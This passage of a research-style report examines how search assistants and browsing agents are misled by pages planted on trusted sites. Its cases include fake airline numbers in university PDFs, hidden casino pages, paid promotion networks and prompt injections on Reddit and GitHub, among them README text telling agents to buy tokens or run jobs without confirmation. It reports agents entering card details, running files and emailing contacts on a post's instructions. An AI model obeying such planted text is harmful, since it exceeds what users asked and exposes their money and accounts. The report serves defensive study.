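of cases. If s is 1%, accuracy is 89.1%, and a test on general questions would hardly register the loss. But injected pages cluster around profitable searches, as in the earlier casino example. If s is 90% for searches for a particular company's support number, the same rule gives the right answer only 9% of the time.

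Unlike ordinary errors, injected spam can be aimed at the domains that models favour. The more predictably models favour a domain, the more an attacker gains by placing a page on it. The SearchGEO prompt recommends checking that a domain is authentic, which can expose an invented institute. That check would not expose the fake support number on the University of Michigan's share drive, because the address really belonged to the university.

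## What search assistants do with pages planted on trusted sites

In most tests of source labels, researchers give the page directly to the model. In actual use, a page planted on a real website reaches the model only if the search assistant retrieves it, and the user sees little of that process. Suppose a scammer uploads a PDF with a fake airline support number to example.edu, and a traveller asks a search assistant how to call that airline.

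### From the question to the citation

The assistant turns a user's question into one or more search queries. For each query, a search engine returns a list of results with titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets. The assistant discards some results, reorders the rest and may open a few pages in full. A language model then writes the answer, and the assistant adds links to some of the pages.

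| Stage | What the PDF needs | How the university's reputation can help | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | Wording that matches the query | It can't | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval | A high place in the search results | Site-wide ranking signals | Nothing directly, though a similar search gives a rough idea |
| Selection | A place among the results the assistant keeps | A credibility score, if the assistant uses one | Nothing |
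| Answer | A model that copies the number | The .edu address is part of the model's input | The text |
| Citation | A link in the answer | The link may reassure the traveller | The link |

With a commercial assistant, outsiders usually see only the last two stages. If the PDF appears in an answer, they can't tell whether the university's domain influenced the model or only got the file onto the first page of search results.

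An assistant cites a planted page if its answer links to the page, and mentions the page's claim if the claim appears in the answer's text, with or without a link. A user believes the claim if they accept it, for instance by dialling a phone number given on the page. An assistant may cite a page without using it in the text, and may mention a number only to warn against it. The studies of planted pages count citations and mentions but don't measure belief.

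### Fake support numbers

The PDFs on the University of Michigan's share drive were part of a campaign that used many sites. ZeroFox also names servers at Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Maryland and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers wrote pages as questions, put them on these sites as PDFs, and copied the text to sites where anyone can post, such as Goodreads. They also shared long lists of addresses on the text-sharing site Pastebin, probably so search engines would find the files.

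In December 2025 another security company, Aurascape, reported what it believed was the first real campaign to make AI assistants recommend scam airline phone numbers, although ZeroFox had described a very similar one five months earlier. Aurascape found the planted text on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube and Yelp. According to Gizmodo, the scammers copied the exact wording of likely questions, repeated the airline's name and the fake number several times, and used lists or a question-and-answer format, which models can easily summarize.

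At least two search assistants repeated the planted phone numbers. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’* reports that Perplexity gave a scam call centre's number when asked for the official Emirates reservations line, and did the same for British Airways. Google's AI Overviews also returned fake numbers.

When Gizmodo repeated the Emirates question, Perplexity this time declined to give a number and pointed to the airline's own website. It warned that numbers in search results and PDFs were often spam, so its searches were probably still turning up the planted files.

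Both reports come from companies that sell security services, and neither gives a rate. They show that scammers put fake numbers on trusted sites and that assistants sometimes repeated numbers from such campaigns, but not that the .edu and .gov addresses made the difference. The scammers spread their text across university servers, Goodreads, YouTube and Yelp, so an assistant could have picked up a number from any of them. ZeroFox credits the number of posts and the variety of sites as well as the sites' reputation. Separating these causes would require publishing the same text on a reputable site and an unknown one, then counting how often assistants repeat it from each.

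For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" to seven AI search products. The 36% can include numbers that are out of date, belong to another department or were guessed by the model, so it doesn't measure how often the products give fraudulent numbers.

TechNadu's *Google AI Scam* describes a real estate executive who lost money after calling a number from Google's AI results that appeared to be the customer service line of Royal Caribbean, a cruise company. The account doesn't identify the website that supplied the number.

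### Casino pages on hacked and expired domains

James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, asked ChatGPT to recommend casinos and then looked up the pages it cited. One, titled "best online slots UK 2025", was on the website of an American summer camp. Its text was white on a white background, so a user who followed the citation would have seen a blank page.

TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes more of Brockbank's cases. A lawyer's working website contained hidden pages recommending British casinos. A site once connected with a United Nations youth coalition promoted "casinos not on GamStop", the British scheme that lets gamblers ban themselves from betting sites. The page's only outside link led to another repurposed domain. ChatGPT also cited the former domain of a defunct arts charity, which the BBC, CNN and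 Bloomberg had once linked to.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* points out that the testing was done by one person and was not a comprehensive study. The testing shows that ChatGPT can cite both an injected page on a working site and a page on a domain that has changed owners.

TechRadar goes further and concludes that ChatGPT still treats an expired domain as trustworthy because of its old reputation. That is plausible, but the examples can't confirm it. ChatGPT may have cited whatever its search returned, and a search for casinos outside GamStop may return few respectable pages. Brockbank also couldn't rule out that the spammers had published the pages to provide links to other sites, in which case ChatGPT's citations were an unintended side effect.

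### Posting where assistants already look

Spammers don't need to hack a reputable website if search assistants cite sites where anyone can open an account. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, put 120 questions to ten assistants in March 2026. They collected 17,211 citations of pages on 6,356 domains.

The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ordinary users can publish on an average of eight of each assistant's ten most-cited domains.

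To measure how hard it is to publish on such platforms, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. But Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required 1,000 followers, and Reddit expected new users to build up a record of well-received posts first.

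The researchers then invented a concept that no website mentioned and published articles about it on nine platforms that the assistants often cited. They did the same for an invented product and for a particular opinion on an existing subject. Each article contained markers, such as made-up phrases and figures, that could be traced to it. Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about the invented concept. The table covers each assistant's answers about that concept from the day of its first citation.

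| Assistant | Answers | Cited an article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 46% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of these answers without repeating any marker, while two thirds of Doubao's answers contained a marker. Counting only citations would understate the difference between the two assistants.

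The table overstates the articles' reach because it leaves out the days before each assistant found them. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker.

An invented concept is also easy to get into answers, because no other page discusses it. The opinion had to compete with existing pages, and even after the first citation only 3.5% of answers contained one of its markers. A planted phone number for an airline would also face competition, at least from the airline's own site. But the result wasn't limited to one invented concept, since nine of ten further invented subjects also produced a citation or a marker.

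The researchers drafted the articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. Machine-written text wouldn't have made the articles stand out. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the sources cited by four assistants through a detection tool, which classed about 16% of them as AI-generated.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of host mattered. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and published one of each pair on a platform that assistants often cited and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first citation or marker all five times. The researchers then added posts to the weaker platforms. The most successful of these needed 20 posts to produce a citation or marker, and a self-hosted WordPress site remained uncited after a week and 40 posts.

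This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the host than the scam reports do, because the articles were alike. But it covers only five pairs, and the WordPress result comes from one of them. The researchers chose the stronger platforms by how often assistants cited them, which isn't the same as a reputation for accuracy. A search engine may also take longer to index a new website, but a spammer who wants quick results benefits from an established site either way.

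Choosing a good host increased citations more than publishing more articles on it. On Sohu, a Chinese portal, subjects with one article received 24 citations in total, and those with 20 articles received 128. The invented subjects differed for each number of articles, so even that increase may not be entirely due to the extra articles.

Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove it from search assistants' answers. The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing some of them four days later. Assistants could likewise keep citing a planted PDF after a university deletes it.

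Finally, they paid a commercial service $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of the payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. The vendor used established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so a rule against new accounts wouldn't have stopped it. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often.

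### The content-injection barrier

Testing 22 platforms by hand is slow, and assistants cite thousands of domains. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, used a quicker method. They sort cited sites by a "content-injection barrier", meaning how hard it is to publish something with that kind of publisher's authority. The method suits questions about political parties, for which the categories are as follows:

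- Primary sources are the party's own websites, and opponent sources are those of rival parties.
- Low-barrier sources are open platforms and personal sites, where the author can publish freely.
- Medium-barrier sources are news organizations and companies with an editorial process.
- High-barrier sources are academic and government sites.

Two AI models classified each publisher from its address and registration record, and the researchers settled disagreements. They applied the method to 4,200 answers about American and Japanese parties in September 2025. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) used it on another 3,861 answers from May 2026. The table gives shares of each model's citations.

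| Answers | GPT-5, party's own sites | Claude Sonnet 4, party's own sites | Gemini Flash, low-barrier sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | 43.9% | 28.1% | 30.9% |
| US, 2026 | 67.2% | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Japan, 2025 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 19.9% |
| Japan, 2026 | 83.1% | 53.7% | 17.2% |

The two studies used different questions and different versions of Gemini, so the changes between years don't show a trend. In 2026, low-barrier sites supplied at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, but more than a tenth of Gemini's in both countries. An outsider posting on open platforms would have had a much better chance of being cited by Gemini.

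The 2026 study also compared each model's citations with the top ten results from Brave, an independent search engine. For American opposition parties, the share of party websites among the citations differed from their share of the search results by an average of about 16 percentage points for Claude and about 39 for GPT-5. This suggests that Claude stayed fairly close to what a search returned, whereas GPT-5 searched or selected sources differently. Brave is only a stand-in, because the companies don't disclose which search engines they use.

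The models cited parties' own sites less when answering questions about governing parties. For the Republican Party, those sites supplied 10.3% of GPT-5's citations and 0.9% of Claude's, compared with 86.8% and 21.3% for the other American parties. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues conclude that governing parties are more exposed to manipulation. But most of the sites cited instead were medium-barrier ones such as newspapers, where a stranger can't simply post. The user's stated political views barely affected the kinds of source the models cited.

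The 2025 study also compared the wording of answers with that of the cited pages. Low-barrier sources were more common among citations with little similarity to the answer. Like the Perplexity results in the Fudan study, this suggests that assistants cite many pages on open platforms without taking much from them, although a scammer only needs an assistant to repeat a phone number.

The content-injection barrier has the same weakness as domain reputation, because it assigns one level to a whole publisher. Many American answers cited the American Presidency Project, an archive of official documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara. An outsider would find it hard to add a speech to it. A PDF on the University of Michigan's share drive would also count as high-barrier, although scammers put dozens there in a day. Liu and colleagues' method of trying to post would have rated the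 share drive more accurately, but only if someone had thought to test it.

### Thirteen words in a search result

Adding a comment to a page an assistant already uses takes even less work than publishing a new article. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They ran 176 questions on 11 subjects, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open deep-research programs (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). Eight open platforms supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the programs retrieved.

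Search assistants repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products. An attacker who can predict which page an assistant will retrieve therefore doesn't need to know exactly what users will ask.

The researchers used software to alter search results instead of posting anything on real websites. The software intercepted the results and looked for a chosen page, usually the open-platform page that had appeared most often for that subject. If the search engine returned the page, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, which normally had about 25. The added words promoted something invented. In one case, the software added a recommendation for a restaurant called Sol Azteca to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and the restaurant then appeared in Co-STORM's report as "highly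 recommended".

| Program | Search returned the altered page | Report mentioned the invented name, all runs | Report mentioned it, when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last column shows the paper's headline range of 38% to 51%. An attacker would care more about the middle column, which is the first multiplied by the last. No report mentioned the invented name unless the search had returned the altered page.

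How often the assistants recommended a product also depended on what it was. When the search returned the altered page, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance company in two thirds of its reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in only 30%. STORM never recommended the investment.

The simulation favours the attacker because it assumes that no moderator deletes the added words and that the search engine will include them in a very short snippet. A real engine might choose any other part of the thread. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the programs received whole Reddit threads with about 130 promotional words at the end. Even with three altered pages per subject, the invented name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, which is still a lot for text that made up no more than 4% of what the programs retrieved. All the reports came from GPT-4o-mini,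 a small and now old model, so a newer one might do better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without polluting the real web, so they counted citations instead. Across the same 176 questions, open platforms supplied 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research. Heavy reliance on such platforms is evidently avoidable.

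The researchers then tried several defences:

| Defence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block eight open platforms | Removes the altered pages | Co-STORM uses 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and loses users' first-hand advice |
| Have a language model check each result | Accuracy not measured | 7% to 11% more model calls for open platforms only, 33% to 61% more for all pages |
| Reject text that looks unnatural | Fails, because the planted text is more fluent than ordinary posts | Would discard genuine posts first |
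| Compare the finished report with a clean one | Fails, because the two are very similar | Needs a clean report to compare |

The paper says blocking open platforms makes reports worse, but the measured harm was small. An automatic grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that such scores barely reflect the loss of personal experience. That may be true for questions about restaurants, but there is little personal experience to lose when the question is about a company's phone number. Blocking open platforms would also do nothing about a PDF planted on example.edu, a limit the researchers acknowledge when they mention other kinds of compromised sites.

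### A promotion network at work

Laboratory attacks don't show whether anyone does this on a large scale. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial network in China that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other clients named in those accounts' articles, which led to more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or promoted a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

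The researchers found 3,755 accounts on three platforms and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 suspected promotional articles. Only the two ordered articles are certain to be paid promotion, so most of the labels are inferences. A human reader agreed with the labels on 89% of the 153 articles checked, but chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

The articles mostly promote ordinary goods, such as skin cream and liver tablets, and many are written as rankings. The accounts have very few followers; the median on Bilibili, a video site that also publishes articles, was nine. The network evidently depends on search engines and assistants to reach readers.

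In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants the kinds of questions that the articles answer. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network's share of these pages depends on which of three counts is used. The strict count includes only pages by known network accounts. The extended count adds apparent copies on other sites. The broad count adds every page that names the client in question, including genuine journalism.

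| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

Wenxin accounts for most of the overall strict figure. It cited 338 of the pages, and about 61 of those (18%) meet the strict measure, out of about 71 for all nine assistants. The strict share for the other eight together is only about 1%.

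Wenxin found most of these pages on Baijiahao, an open publishing platform also owned by Baidu. In the Fudan study, Baijiahao was Wenxin's most-cited domain, and no other assistant cited it at all. The host mattered a great deal to Wenxin's citations, apparently because Baidu owns it rather than because its authors had earned trust. Of the network accounts that had promoted the clients in question, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

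In a separate set of 334 answers, search assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. Clients that published more articles were not mentioned more often. In the first set, the assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of other answers. This correlation doesn't prove the articles caused the mentions, because some clients also receive genuine coverage.

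Assistants treated a claim from one bicycle maker's campaign differently. The network's articles describe the industry as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin endorsed the client's place in this hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini also endorsed it. Google AI Overviews mentioned the hierarchy but named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

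The assistants also did better when independent evidence existed. When asked whether a stock-tipping service that the network promotes was reliable, they mentioned the service's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

### What has changed since

Few of the responses address trusted hosts directly. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) still described fake numbers in Google's AI summaries in March 2026, eight months after ZeroFox's report. It quotes Lily Ray, an SEO specialist, who considers Google's small warning that AI can make mistakes inadequate. Ray suggests showing no AI summary when a wrong answer could be dangerous. Perplexity's reply to Gizmodo about Emirates took a similar approach. A link to the airline's website is probably more useful to the traveller than a phone number of uncertain origin.

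Microsoft and OpenAI have commented on a related problem, chatbots that recommend unlicensed casinos. In Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Microsoft points to automated safety systems and human review, and says it encourages users to check Copilot's sources. Checking would have helped little in the case of the summer camp, whose page was blank. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour. In these statements, neither company explains how its assistant treats hacked or expired domains.

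Host sites can also respond to planted content. After an early version of the Cornell paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognized that promoters were already targeting them and changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack with 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM's reports mentioned an invented compound for 46 of them (10%).

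In China, a national consumer-rights broadcast exposed GEO services in March 2026, and the internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI that covered malicious GEO. Tang and colleagues found that the share of the network's Bilibili articles that were rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall after the broadcast.

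## Why browsing agents cannot rely on a list of trusted domains

A search assistant that relies on the wrong page gives a wrong answer, which the user can ignore. A browsing agent may install software or spend money before the user sees anything, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and other accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that these abilities make an agent a more valuable target. In SearchGEO's software test, GPT-5.4 mini only told users how to install an invented add-on, but an agent with permission to install software could have installed it for them.

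A browsing agent's model receives the user's request and the web page's text as one stream and cannot reliably separate them. Attackers can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions for the model in a web page, email or document. One defence is an allowlist of sites that the agent may visit, but this controls only where the agent goes, and on many sites strangers write much of the text.

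### What current products check

Companies that use Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can set an allowlist and a blocklist to control which addresses Claude can open and act on, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. Anthropic also blocks adult and known piracy sites for everyone. A user can choose to always allow actions on a particular site. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorization there, and it is not allowed to make purchases at all.

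OpenAI checks the exact URL instead of the site's reputation, according to *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An attacker can trick an agent into adding a user's email address to a URL and then read it in the website's logs. So before an agent opens a URL automatically, the system looks for it in an index of public pages. The crawler that builds this index has no access to users' conversations, so a URL it has already found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the URL isn't in the index, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI notes that this check doesn't make the page's content trustworthy.

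In Chrome, Google limits its agent to origins relevant to the task. An origin is roughly one host name, such as library.example.edu, so this limit is narrower than a rule for the whole domain. A separate model reviews each proposed action using only a description of it, so text on the page can't reach that model directly. AiNews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails* adds that Chrome asks for approval before purchases and before opening banking or medical sites.

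| Check | What it examines | When | How a planted page could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or blocklist (Anthropic) | The site's address | Before the agent opens or acts on a page | It is on an allowed site |
| Index of public addresses (OpenAI) | The exact address | Before the agent opens it automatically | A crawler has already found it |
| Relevant origins (Google) | The origin | Before the agent uses a site | It is on a site the task requires |
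| Content filter (Anthropic) | The page's text | As the text reaches the model | It reads like ordinary advice |
| Action review (Anthropic, Google) | The proposed action | Before the action runs | The action resembles what the user asked for |
| Confirmation (all three) | The action, as the user sees it | Before sensitive actions | The user approves without looking closely |

Users can weaken some of these protections. In Claude in Chrome's "Skip all approvals" mode, for example, nothing checks the agent's actions automatically.

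### Hostile posts on allowed platforms

The best-known test of this problem used Reddit, which many people would put on an allowlist. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote posts that told agents to continue the user's task on a linked website they controlled. They gave Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent, private information such as a credit card number. The agent started on a post in most of the counted trials, but in ten it was given the address of the researchers' fake shop and saw no post.

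| Test | Trials in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent reaches a fake shop through Reddit and enters card details | 10 of 10 |
| Agent receives the fake shop's address directly | 0 of 10 |
| Agent downloads and runs a file from a suspicious website | 10 of 10 |
| Agent emails the user's contacts asking for money or card details | 10 of 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents place implicit trust in established platforms. That may be right, but the posts also contained instructions that the agent didn't get when it received the address directly, so the first two rows differ in both platform and wording. Putting the same post on an unknown site would separate the two effects. The results also don't show how often an agent would come across such a post on its own. The researchers had planned to count successes against a second agent, MultiOn, but it went offline before they could.

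Anthropic has since added protections against these attacks. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes training Claude to refuse malicious instructions, scanning untrusted content and screening actions, and reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. This rate isn't directly comparable with 10 out of 10 because the product and attacks differ. Requiring users to confirm downloads and sensitive information would have interrupted the card and file tests, provided the user noticed the problem. Anthropic still advises users to avoid sites with "user-generated content from unknown sources", which would rule out Reddit.

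Attackers have tried to plant instructions for AI agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. Anyone with an account can report a bug there, and many projects use AI agents to sort the reports. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 2,281 items with hidden text for AI systems. Two thirds were projects' notes to their own agents, and 43 were attacks.

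That is one attack in 3.3 million items, but the attackers chose where to place them. Nineteen of the 43 targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic, and 24 were addressed to a particular agent that the project used. The most common aim was to steal the agent's passwords or access keys. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the attacks were still in place.

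A rule against new accounts would have caught few of the attackers, since the median account was 2.8 years old. An agent whose job is to work on GitHub can't block the site. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the models read the text stopped every attack, though it would also have removed the projects' legitimate notes.

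### Links, redirects and uploaded files

Li and colleagues' attacks depended on a link from Reddit to a fake shop on another website. An agent that checked every new address against a strict allowlist would not have followed the link, because the shop wouldn't have been on the list. Checking only the starting address would not have prevented this.

Open redirects, like those on university sites, make a list of trusted domains less reliable because a link can begin with a trusted name and lead to another site. OpenAI gives this as one reason such a list isn't enough, but doesn't describe a real theft that happened this way. The remedy is to check every address in the redirect chain, including the last.

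Even if every address is legitimate, an agent can cause harm by carrying information between sites. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading the user's data on another, but an agent with access to both sites can read the data on one and type it into the other. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing agents frequently violated the policy, even when nobody was attacking them.

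*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A user asked Comet to summarize a page, and hidden text on the page made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's email. The email site was genuine, and a list of trusted domains would probably have included it.

Wang and colleagues propose enforcing the policy on agents, but *SPIDES* (2026) argues that this misses leaks within one site. Nakibly and Babo cite an example in which a public bug report led an agent to reveal private code. Both the report and the code were on GitHub, so no rule about domains or origins would have separated them.

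Allowed hosts also serve files from strangers. Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs (introductory files) of the two million most popular GitHub projects and found two attacks, each in a project and a renamed copy of it. In one, the project's own lead developer had added an instruction for visitors' AI systems to buy a particular digital token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to download and run a long training job "without asking the user for confirmation". Nakibly and Babo don't report whether any visitor's agent obeyed.

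A PDF like the fake support ones on the University of Michigan's share drive could equally contain instructions for an agent.

### How common hostile instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) is one of the first large measurements of prompt injections on the live web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so they reviewed all the matches, partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million searched, across 285 hosts.

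The researchers also recorded who had put the text there:

| Who added the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content to a platform, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for instance in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators wrote about 81% of the instructions, but on 106 of the 285 hosts (37%) the text came from someone else. On those hosts, the operator's reputation is weak evidence of who wrote the instruction.

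Another 3,312 examples of these instructions, from two other search services, brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce nonsense. Thousands more told AI systems not to reuse the site's content or were meant to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a page or a job candidate, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

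In April 2026 Google reported a similar mix of pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with few sophisticated attacks. It also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the instructions. The models followed 3.9% of them when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its full code, probably because plain text removed the signs that an instruction had been hidden from human readers. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. All the models only wrote summaries, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

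The count is a minimum because it excludes most social media, instructions in images, wording the researchers didn't search for, and hostile text that cloaked sites show only to AI agents.

### What domain lists do well

An allowlist blocks a scam site registered this morning, while a blocklist can't block it until someone discovers it. An allowlist also greatly reduces the number of pages where an agent could encounter hostile text. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injected instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. Job boards, web hosts and shopping sites were partial exceptions, with higher rates even among some popular domains.

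Li and colleagues themselves recommend allowlists, along with checks for redirects and confirmation before an agent visits a new domain or downloads a file. Anthropic advises companies to start with a restrictive list and expand it. A restrictive list suits an agent that only needs a payroll system and an internal staff directory, where few outsiders can add content.

An agent that compares products or plans trips needs to visit many sites, and many of them are full of reviews and listings written by strangers. If the list of trusted domains is short, users will see frequent warnings, which OpenAI cautions can teach them to click through without thinking. Adding enough domains to avoid this will bring in sites where attackers can post. Even a short list has this problem if it includes the user's email, since anyone can send them a message.

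### Limiting what web text can trigger

A developer can also limit the damage an agent does after a page misleads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so the company's software caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do harm, so a developer can similarly restrict the action.

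Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular printer cartridge from their usual online shop for no more than $40 and have it sent to their home. While comparing cartridges, the agent reads a hostile post on a forum that, like the shop, is on the allowlist. The payment software, which runs separately from the model, allows only the purchase of a cartridge from that shop, for up to $40, delivered to the saved address. Any other purchase requires the user's approval.

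| What the post persuades the agent to do | Allowlist alone | With limits on the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on a newly registered website | Blocked | Blocked |
| Buy a $400 gift card from the usual shop | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Send the cartridge to a stranger's address | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Buy a poor cartridge for $39 from a bad seller in the shop | Allowed | Allowed |

The limits work whether or not the forum belonged on the list. The cartridge may still be bad, but the limits keep the loss below $40.

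The expected loss per purchase is at most

chance of reading hostile text × chance of following it × largest possible loss

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent encounters hostile text in one purchase in 1,000 and follows it 4% of the time. That makes four successful attacks per 100,000 purchases. With a card limit of $2,000 per purchase, users could lose up to $8,000. With the $40 limit, they could lose up to $160.

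An allowlist makes an agent less likely to read hostile text, and better training makes it less likely to follow any hostile text it does read. Attackers can raise both chances again by posting on allowed sites and improving their wording. If the agent followed every hostile post, as Computer Use did in Li and colleagues' tests, the maximum loss would be $200,000 without the spending limit and $4,000 with it.

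Hostile text could make a model ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, so separate software has to enforce the limit. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that gives each input a trust level according to how it arrived, with the operator's instructions at the top and web pages at the bottom. A value derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels, so an address copied from a web page still can't authorize a delivery after the model rewrites it. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't authorize an action in this system if the program is secure and the trust levels are assigned correctly.

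The software also has to determine what an action does. The request a browser sends to a website usually shows this more clearly than the button click that triggered it, so *ceLLMate* (2025) checks the requests. It could, for example, block any request to add a new login key to the user's account on GitLab, a code-sharing site, regardless of what led the agent to make it. The rule blocks only that action, so the agent can still use the rest of the site.

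*SPIDES* says that limits based on the user's task may not detect when hostile text has influenced a request that the task allows. The $39 cartridge is an example. Narrower limits would help, but an agent can't compare products if it can't use anything it reads on the web.

The same applies to downloads. In Li and colleagues' test, the agent saved the file and ran it. A safer agent could save a file but need approval to open it, or run it only in an isolated environment without access to the user's accounts. The approval request should show what the file is and what it will be able to do. A request that shows only the name of a trusted university repeats the domain check and may reassure the user for the wrong reason.

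None of this protects a user who acts on a false answer. Shkolnikov's system lets web text inform an answer as long as it doesn't trigger an action. An agent could therefore still give a traveller the fake airline number from a PDF on example.edu, and the traveller would call it.

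## Signals that could refine or replace trust in the whole domain

A search assistant needs evidence about the PDF itself, beyond the university's reputation, to keep the fake airline number on example.edu out of its answers. Several signals could provide that evidence, with different drawbacks.

### Scores for a section or page

The smallest change is to rate parts of a site separately, as Google does with some sections. A new section has no record, so a simple approach is to start it with the domain's score and let checks of its own pages gradually take over:

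score = (n × section average + k × domain score) / (n + k)

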